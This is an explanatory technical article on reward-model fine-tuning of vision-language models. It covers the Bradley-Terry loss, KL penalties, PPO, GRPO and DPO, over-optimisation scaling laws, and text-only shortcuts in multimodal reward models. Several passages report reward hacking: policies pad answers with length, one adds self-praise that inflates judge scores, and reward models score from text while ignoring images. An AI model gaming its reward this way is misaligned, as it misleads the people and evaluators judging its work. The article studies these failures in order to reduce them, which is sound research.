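# Reward-model fine-tuning of vision-language models and of jointly trained language-model agents: stability, reward hacking and coordination

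## What is reward-model fine-tuning, and how does it fail in text-only models?

Reward-model fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training so that it gives answers people prefer. In that initial training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and well informed, but it may still continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

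Developers have since applied the method to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and to groups of language-model agents that work on a task together. In every setting, the reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard enough against it can raise its score in ways that nobody intended.

### The three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of reward-model fine-tuning that later work treats as standard, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model was trained to predict them token by token, on roughly 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000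 prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, which were used to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answers prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer to a prompt x has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

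P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises, over all the collected pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives the answer the human chose a probability of 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The pairs that the reward model orders wrongly therefore change its parameters most during training.

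The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't specify which features of an answer should determine its score, so the reward model can learn any feature that correlates with the labellers' choices, such as accuracy, a confident tone or length. With images, it can also learn a pattern in the text that predicts those choices without using the picture. The labels are noisy as well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had provided the training data with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70 per cent accuracy.

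In the third stage the policy does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The logarithm measures how far the policy has moved on that answer, so an answer that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. In the exact solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. As β decreases, the solution shifts from almost matching the starting model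 to being determined mainly by the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In their final models they also mixed in some ordinary next-token training, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered performance on several public benchmarks.

The method gained its reputation from the InstructGPT results. Labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

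### Turning scores into updates

Reinforcement-learning algorithms use an output's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, to decide whether to reinforce it. The baseline is needed because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The four algorithms that recur in this field differ largely in how they obtain the baseline.

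Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which obtains the baseline from a value function. This is an additional language model that learns to predict, at each point in an answer, the reward still to come. PPO also computes the ratio of each token's probability to its probability before the update. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit, typically 20 per cent, in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

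Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value function, which saves the memory an extra model would need. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers (64 in the original work). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss.

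Suppose a group has four answers, one correct with a reward of 1 and three wrong with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens in the sensible steps of a solution that went wrong at the end. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences among nearly equal rewards, which is one source of unstable training.

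*Back to Basics* (2024) applied REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to learning from human feedback. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, the correct answer would receive +1 and each wrong answer −0.33.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's advantage calculation but raises the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 per cent so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It also replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, weights every token equally rather than every answer, and softens the penalty for overlong answers. It drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Trained with the full recipe and a reward for correct final answers, a 32-billion-parameter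 model scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent under plain GRPO.

### Where the reward comes from

*DAPO* obtained that last result with a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes, rather than a reward model in the original sense. The reward was +1 if the final answer matched the known answer and −1 otherwise. Its developers chose this because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, and they rewrote their mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can compare without error. A third option is a judge model, a general language model that receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. It needs no training on comparisons, although some developers train models specifically for judging.

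Current training combines these sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, places learned reward models mainly in preference tuning, which aims for a style and helpfulness that are hard to define with rules. Developers use verifiable rewards for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. Judge models supply much of the preference data that people once supplied, and they grade finished models, though they tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks that test how well they score responses. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model at length on verifiable rewards for reasoning problems, then added preference reward models in a final stage for general use. More recently, developers have used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then taught a single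 final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

Each source's score departs from the goal in a different way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as lossy compressions of what people want. A reward model reduces many considerations to one number. A judge model's scores reflect its own biases, which the policy can learn to exploit. An automatic check tests only the result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as high as a sound derivation. Evidence from one kind of reward therefore may not apply to another. Much of the recent work on images and on teams of agents uses verifiable rewards or judges, without any human preferences.

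### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises in place of the real goal. Reward hacking means raising that score without getting better at the intended task, or while getting worse at it. Over-optimisation is the phase of training in which the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls.

Length is the familiar example of reward hacking in text-only models. Longer answers are often more thorough, so they win many comparisons, and a reward model can learn to credit the length as well as the thoroughness. The policy can then raise its reward more easily by padding answers than by improving them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Smaller models,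 and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting point, but it did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Quality was judged by another model, GPT-4, but the result is still evidence that removing one known bias does not necessarily remove the problem.

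Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels cost too much to collect at every stage of training, they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the proxy picks the best of n answers. They also tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

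In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

and under best-of-n sampling it followed R = d · (a − b · d), where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the early gain and the second is the growing cost of trusting the proxy. For best-of-n sampling the peak comes at d = a / 2b, and everything after that point is wasted or harmful. The curve also predicted new data: the researchers fitted the best-of-n form on values of n up to 1,000, and it held up to 60,000.

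Well-behaved random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in the true score. Selecting on such a proxy would favour some answers only because their errors were positive, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors are not well-behaved or some other mechanism is at work. Wang and colleagues favour one possible mechanism, in which optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

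Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. At a given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

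Later work has extended the finding more than it has overturned it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, so the rise and fall does not depend on having one. The 2022 experiments had also left the role of data vague, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a rule for it. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

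√( min{ log M, K } )

The reasoning treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log n. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget misses possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

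Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, against 57 per cent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost equally well, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. Under the formula, five hundred times as much data raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. The gold scores again came from a model, so it remains untested whether the same curve describes human judgement.

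### Teams of agents, and models that see

A multi-agent language-model system consists of several language-model agents that exchange messages while working on one task. Each agent has its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, and often tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator splits the task among subagents, which report back. In others, the agents argue for rival answers, or one drafts and another criticises. The agents may be separate models or a single model running under different instructions. Developers can combine models that they trained separately, or use joint training, which updates two or more of the agents in the same run. A joint run often has only one reward, for the team's final result, which raises the problem of working out which agent, message or step deserves credit for it, known as credit assignment.

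A vision-language model adds an image encoder to a language model. In the most common design, the encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them in sequence with the words of the prompt and writes its answer as text. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) surveys several such systems, including one that joins the image encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna and another that joins CLIP to the older GPT-2. For reinforcement learning, the model's situation at each step is the image, the prompt and the tokens written so far, and its action is still the choice of the next token. The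 Bradley-Terry loss, the KL penalty and the four algorithms therefore keep the same formulas, except that x now stands for a prompt and a picture.

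## What changes when the model being trained takes images as input?

An answer about a picture can read well and still misdescribe it. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. LLaVA counted three oysters in a photograph of five, and it said yes when asked whether the jam on a slice of plain toast was strawberry. Researchers call a claim a hallucination when the image does not support it. Hallucinations were common even in the best models of the time. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people checked answers to 146 prompts and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4V.

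The formulas stay the same with images, but the work at each stage changes. Annotators have to check each answer against the image as well as compare it with the other answer. The reward model has to interpret images accurately enough to detect the policy's mistakes. Training data is scarcer. LLaVA learned to follow instructions from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues, while Flan, a text-only collection from the same period, had over 100 million examples.

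Many of the errors come from the language model's expectations. Yu and colleagues found, for example, that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly mentioned typical living-room objects at a rate of 25.2 per cent across all test images and 41.8 per cent in pictures of living rooms. The model had evidently learned what living rooms tend to contain and named those things whether or not they were there.

The training data also introduces errors. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object positions without access to the images, so some of the dialogues contradict the images. People who write training examples cannot know which details the model can make out, so training on their examples can teach it to guess. Random cropping, a routine way to add variety to image data, can remove an object that the accompanying text still describes. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, allowing cropping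 raised the share of answers with hallucinations from 55.5 to 59.6 per cent.

### The first transfer: LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues made the first successful transfer of RLHF to a vision-language model, which they called LLaVA-RLHF. They collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000. Their supervised model produced pairs of answers to questions about images, and crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair. The answer that hallucinated more lost, and helpfulness counted only when neither answer contained a hallucination. The distinctions could be very fine, and one worked example for the crowdworkers depended on whether a cat's paws lay under its chest or in front of it. In the published version of that example, the label favours the answer that the explanation faults.

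The reward model was initialized from the supervised vision-language model so that it would already have some ability to interpret images. But the supervised model was poorly grounded in the images, and the reward model inherited this weakness. As a result, it did not penalize the policy's outputs for made-up details that it could not check.

The reinforcement-learning stage followed the text-only recipe. The researchers ran PPO for about 500 steps with a KL weight of 0.1, on 50,000 image conversations and 22,000 questions with known answers. They used only the first question of each conversation because later turns would have put earlier hallucinations into the prompt.

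In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, and the policy raised its score by writing longer answers that were no better grounded in the image. Longer answers are a familiar reward hack in text-only training, but they do more damage here because each extra sentence of description could mention something that isn't in the picture.

Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF) gave the reward model information that the policy did not have. This was five human-written captions for ordinary photographs and a set of written rationales for some knowledge questions. The reward model received this text both while learning from the comparisons and while scoring answers, so it could check claims against the text when its vision was too weak. The reward also included a bonus for matching the known answer, where there was one, and a length penalty that was heaviest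 for detailed descriptions. For complex reasoning questions, the penalty was replaced by a small bonus for longer answers.

The results for the policy with 7 billion parameters were as follows. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
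| Plain RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. The results differ because the benchmarks penalise different things. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer against one written by text-only GPT-4, which favours full and engaging replies. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, chosen because the original LLaVA hallucinated on them, and GPT-4 checks each answer for false claims against a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image. A longer answer can therefore score higher on LLaVA-Bench for its added detail without improving on MMHal-Bench, where any invented detail counts against it.

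Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score, but the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the known answers or the length penalty. The score counts how informative answers are as well as how accurate, and by these measures the method made answers more useful without making hallucinated answers less common. The share of answers containing a hallucination was 67 per cent after supervised training and 68 per cent after Fact-RLHF. At 13 billion parameters it went from 55 to 57 per cent.

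The measure has weaknesses too. Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94 per cent of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but warned that short or evasive answers could score well. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the written notes it was given on each image were incomplete, so they used human checkers instead.

### Correcting answers instead of ranking them

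Yu and colleagues thought that ranking whole answers was part of the problem. Two long descriptions may each have merits and mistakes, and annotators often disagree about which is better overall. The label also doesn't show which sentence decided the ranking. A model trained on such labels may learn from incidental differences in wording, a common source of reward hacking.

For the RLHF-V dataset, annotators rewrote only the hallucinated parts of each answer. The original and corrected versions formed a preference pair that differed in little except the errors. The dataset covered 1,400 prompts, and answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20 per cent and numbers for 17 per cent.

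RLHF-V has no separate reward model. It uses a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Rearranging that solution gives the reward that any policy implies: β · log(π / π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two answers, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

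loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Ordinary DPO weights all tokens in an answer equally. Yu and colleagues gave tokens in the corrected parts five times the weight of the others, then divided by the total weight so that long answers gained no advantage. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens would carry 25 per cent of the weight instead of 6 per cent.

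Human checkers found object hallucinations in 33.6 per cent of the base model's answers and 21.9 per cent of RLHF-V's, a relative fall of 34.8 per cent. The rate for all types of hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. Ordinary supervised training on a set of human-answered visual questions achieved half of this second reduction without preference data, bringing the rate down to 65.1 per cent. It did not reduce object errors, however, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections. The extra weighting mattered less, since plain DPO on the same pairs brought the overall rate down to 57.5 per cent.

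Training on 200 corrected answers reduced hallucinations about as much as training on roughly 2,000 rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. But the evaluation was small, and correcting an answer takes an annotator more work than choosing between two.

### AI feedback and larger human datasets

A cheaper option was to have a model compare answers. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example, Silkie, which was trained with DPO on preferences obtained by prompting GPT-4V. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) introduced an open model trained specifically to evaluate answers about images, whose scores supplied the preferences for repeated rounds of DPO. Policies trained this way beat those trained with LLaVA-RLHF's human-preference reward model on five of six benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, and on all six at 72 billion. Using GPT-4o as the evaluator for three rounds would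 have cost about $690. Some of these benchmarks, including LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench, rely on a judge model, so the result partly reflects agreement between two models' preferences.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that models still missed the small visual differences that separate good answers, and returned to human annotation on a much larger scale. They reduced 10 million questions to about 30,000, covering photographs, charts, mathematics, video and safety. They grouped the questions by image rather than by wording to keep the set varied, because the same question can need quite different answers when the image changes. More than 50 annotators spent two months rating answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranking them, and explaining the rankings. A question that needed a long answer took over eight minutes on average. When all the answers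 were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they inserted errors into some to create a contrast. This work produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs.

Separate ratings record judgements that a single ranking would combine. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) goes further by requiring annotators to ignore safety when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3, so a bare refusal gets 0 even when refusing is the right response.

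Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with another variant of DPO, one that gives more weight to pairs whose answers their reward model scored far apart. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2 to 13.9 per cent. The hallucination results followed the same pattern as LLaVA-RLHF's. The average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54 per cent, even with twelve times as many comparisons as LLaVA-RLHF had and a better base model. On another test, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.0 to 41.7 per cent.

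### Reward models that explain before they score

The written explanations in MM-RLHF also made possible a new kind of reward model, which writes a critique of an answer and then uses that critique to score the answer. The annotators' explanations were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller training examples under instructions not to add new claims.

On 170 held-out pairs, a reward model trained only to score chose the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. Training it on the annotators' original notes raised this to 79 per cent, and training it on the expanded notes raised it to 85 per cent. When the researchers supplied human critiques at the time of scoring, accuracy reached 93 per cent, so most of the errors left after training on the expanded notes came from the critique.

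The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, which favours the model. On a separate benchmark it averaged 50.2 per cent, ahead of the open models in the comparison but well behind GPT-4o at 62.4. The evaluator from *LLaVA-Critic* scored only 45 per cent on the MM-RLHF pairs, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to training data dominated by conversations and everyday photographs. A reward model can evidently do well on familiar kinds of image and question and poorly on others.

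*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train the reward model. The model reads two answers, works out which principles should decide between them, and writes a score for each. It earns +1 if it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, and −1 otherwise. The human label thus serves as a verifiable reward, so nobody has to write example critiques. Supplying the principles in advance improved accuracy on the training dataset but reduced it on three others, apparently because the model applied them too rigidly.

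GRPO needs a score for each answer, but this reward model compares answers in pairs. For each prompt, the policy produced five answers, and the reward model compared every pair in both orders, for 20 comparisons in total. An answer's reward was the average of its scores. On a separate set of human-scored answers, this averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.37 to 0.43, which is close to GPT-4o's 0.48 but only moderate.

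The full method improved performance by an average of 18.1 per cent across seven benchmarks and four policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters, compared with 5.3 per cent for the conventional RLHF baseline. Conventional RLHF using GRPO with a score-only reward model lowered one 7-billion-parameter policy's results on four of the seven benchmarks.

The same work also found a case of reward hacking. When the researchers trained both the reward model and the policy for five passes through the data instead of two, the policy began adding long passages in praise of its own answers. GPT-4o, the evaluation judge, gave these answers very high marks, but after the researchers removed the praise by hand, the answers scored below those of the normally trained policy. The researchers suspect that overtraining weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images and made it rely more on the answer's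 claims about its own quality, but they did not test this explanation. The case also casts some doubt on the main reported gain, because a judge model that rewards self-praise may also reward milder habits that nobody thought to remove.

Later reward models have mostly kept the written reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) found that having a vision-language model write out its judgement, as ByteDance did for Seed1.5-VL, worked fairly well without special training and noticeably better with it. *Rationale Matters* (2026) adds a check on the grading criteria that the reward model writes. Its model scored 85.6 per cent on Multimodal Reward Bench with 50,000 training examples, while an earlier model, R1-Reward, scored 82.2 per cent with more than 200,000. *MSRL* (2026) identifies the shortage of labelled multimodal preferences as the main obstacle to training such reward models on a larger scale.

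### Preferences alongside automatic checks

Developers of vision-language models also combine preference rewards with verifiable ones. According to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Seed1.5-VL was trained with both human-preference rewards and automatic verifiers, and MiMo-VL with a similar mixture. For visual reasoning, the survey describes a method adopted from text-only models such as DeepSeek R1, in which the reward is a weighted sum of two checks, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. This avoids training a reward model on preferences, but it rewards a correct answer in full even when the policy guessed it from the wording of the question.

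The most detailed developer account here is Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), which describes an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot divides reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, and mixes text-only and image tasks within each. For both kinds of input, a generative reward model grades open-ended work on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, suitable detail and the appearance of what the policy has made. The developers use several alternative sets of grading criteria to prevent the policy from exploiting the quirks of any single set.

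Where a visual task has a checkable result, a formula takes over, and many of the formulas give partial credit:

- When the policy has to locate objects, the reward depends on how far its boxes overlap the correct ones, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
- When it outlines a shape, the same ratio compares the outline with the correct region.
- When it transcribes text, the reward reflects how many character edits would turn its answer into the correct one.
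- When it counts objects, the reward depends on how far the count is from the true number.

These rules check for many of the errors that LLaVA-RLHF's annotators had to judge by eye, such as miscounted objects and misread signs. However, they need a correct answer for every training image and cannot grade free-form descriptions, which the reward model must still grade.

Training on image tasks with checkable outcomes also improved K2.5's results on text-only tests. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3 to 86.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rewards in this training came from checking outcomes, not from the shared reward model. The report does not compare that model with separate ones for text and images, so the benefit of sharing it is claimed but not demonstrated.

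## Does the reward model use the image when it scores an answer?

A reward model can receive an image with every answer and still base its scores almost entirely on the text. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, or to contain a certain kind of phrase, the model can rank most pairs correctly without checking any claims against the image. This text-only shortcut goes unnoticed when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. It can fail on different kinds of answers, which reinforcement learning produces because the policy changes as it trains. Policies can take similar shortcuts, as *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) found when captions in the prompt revealed the answers.

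### Accuracy with the picture removed

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on three public preference datasets. All three contain questions about images and requests to describe them, but their labels come from different sources. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each of about 79,000 instructions. POVID has about 16,000 instructions, each with a standard answer and a rejected copy to which the dataset's makers added hallucinations. RLHF-V pairs a model's answers with human corrections, and the study used an enlarged version with about 5,000 instructions.

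The researchers built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model. They trained a separate copy on each of the three datasets and tested each one on held-out pairs from all three. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each copy ordered correctly; guessing would give 50.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
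| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4 per cent when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset and 68.1 per cent when they don't. The copy trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

Li and colleagues tested how much accuracy depended on the images by removing them at different stages and testing each model on pairs from its own training dataset. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so the text alone was enough to predict nearly all the labels. Models trained with images lost just 2.8 points when the images were removed only for testing. They too had learned to judge mainly from the text, which the first result couldn't show because those models never saw images.

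Answer length accounts for some of this. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8 per cent of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5 per cent of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers would raise accuracy on RLHF-V and lower it on POVID. But when the researchers balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost little accuracy. The text still contained subtler cues. In POVID, for example, the inserted hallucinations often describe things the question never asked about, and a reward model can learn to mark down any such description, true or false. When the researchers slightly reworded one pair, both the text-only model and the model with images failed to give the better answer the higher score.

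Text is also easier to learn from. An image contains much fine detail, most of it irrelevant to the answer, while a telltale phrase appears directly in the words the model scores. Models tend to learn the easier feature first. Li and colleagues tried to make the visual detail more accessible by letting the model divide each image into more sub-images. This somewhat improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but going from six sub-images to twelve hardly reduced the reliance on text. The amount of data also mattered little. Training on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions gave 78.8 per cent accuracy on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 per cent for the full dataset.

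### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Poor accuracy on a new dataset could have many causes. To isolate the part due to text, Li and colleagues defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), which they computed as follows:

1. Train a reward model on one dataset, with images.
2. Train a second reward model from the same starting weights on the same pairs, without images. This model stands in for the text-only shortcuts that the dataset offers.
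3. Run the text-only model on test pairs from a different dataset, and split them into those it orders correctly and those it gets wrong.
4. Measure the accuracy of the model with images on each group, and subtract the second figure from the first.

If the model with images scored 85 per cent where the shortcuts work and 45 per cent where they fail, its SFD would be 40 points. A model that used the image to judge answers should have a much smaller SFD. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

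Some gap would probably appear even without shortcuts, because both models are likely to fail on pairs that are mislabelled or have two nearly equal answers. The SFD therefore somewhat overstates the reliance on text. But difficult pairs alone are unlikely to explain an average gap of almost 40 points, since the same models performed almost as well without images.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text cannot settle

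The remedy in the same work puts the text-only model to use during training. Two reward models start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, one with images and one without. For each pair, the researchers compute

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_image)

where L_text and L_image are the two models' Bradley-Terry losses on that pair. They multiply the image model's loss by this weight, which they treat as a fixed number so that the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight itself.

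If the image model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, for a loss of 0.13, and the text-only model puts it 2 points behind, for a loss of 2.13, the weight is 2.13 / 2.26, or 0.94. If both models put it 2 points ahead, the weight is 0.5. If only the text-only model ranks the pair correctly, with the same margins, the weight falls to 0.06. Training thus concentrates on pairs where the image adds information. The weight is roughly 1 / (2 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. It ranges from 0.5, when the image removes none of that uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. The text-only model isn't needed after training, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

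Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4 to 90.2. The SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points.

Li and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Selection with the ordinary reward models sometimes lowered the score. On LLaVA-Bench, answers chosen by the ordinary model trained on POVID scored 69.6, compared with 73.3 for InternVL2-8B without selection. Answers chosen by the reweighted version scored 73.8. Reweighted models beat ordinary ones in all nine combinations of training data and benchmark, though sometimes only narrowly.

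A gap of nearly 12 points remains between familiar and unfamiliar data. Reweighting can only emphasise informative pairs that the dataset already contains, and a dataset like POVID, where a text-only model scores 99.5 per cent, has few of them. The method also targets only shortcuts that a text-only model can find. The researchers suggest replacing the text-only model with another, such as one that sees only the background of each picture, but they did not test this. They also did not train a policy against the improved reward model.

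### The same fault in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same weakness. Its loss does not require the preference to depend on the image, so a policy can widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers by making the chosen kind of wording more likely for every image.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed in *mDPO* that this happens in practice. They trained Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 of the GPT-4V preference pairs behind Silkie, once with the images and once without. The version without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. More data didn't help ordinary DPO either.

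Their fix, mDPO, adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. The policy has to find the chosen answer more likely with the original image than with a damaged one:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen | original) / π_ref(chosen | original)) − log(π(chosen | damaged) / π_ref(chosen | damaged)) ] )

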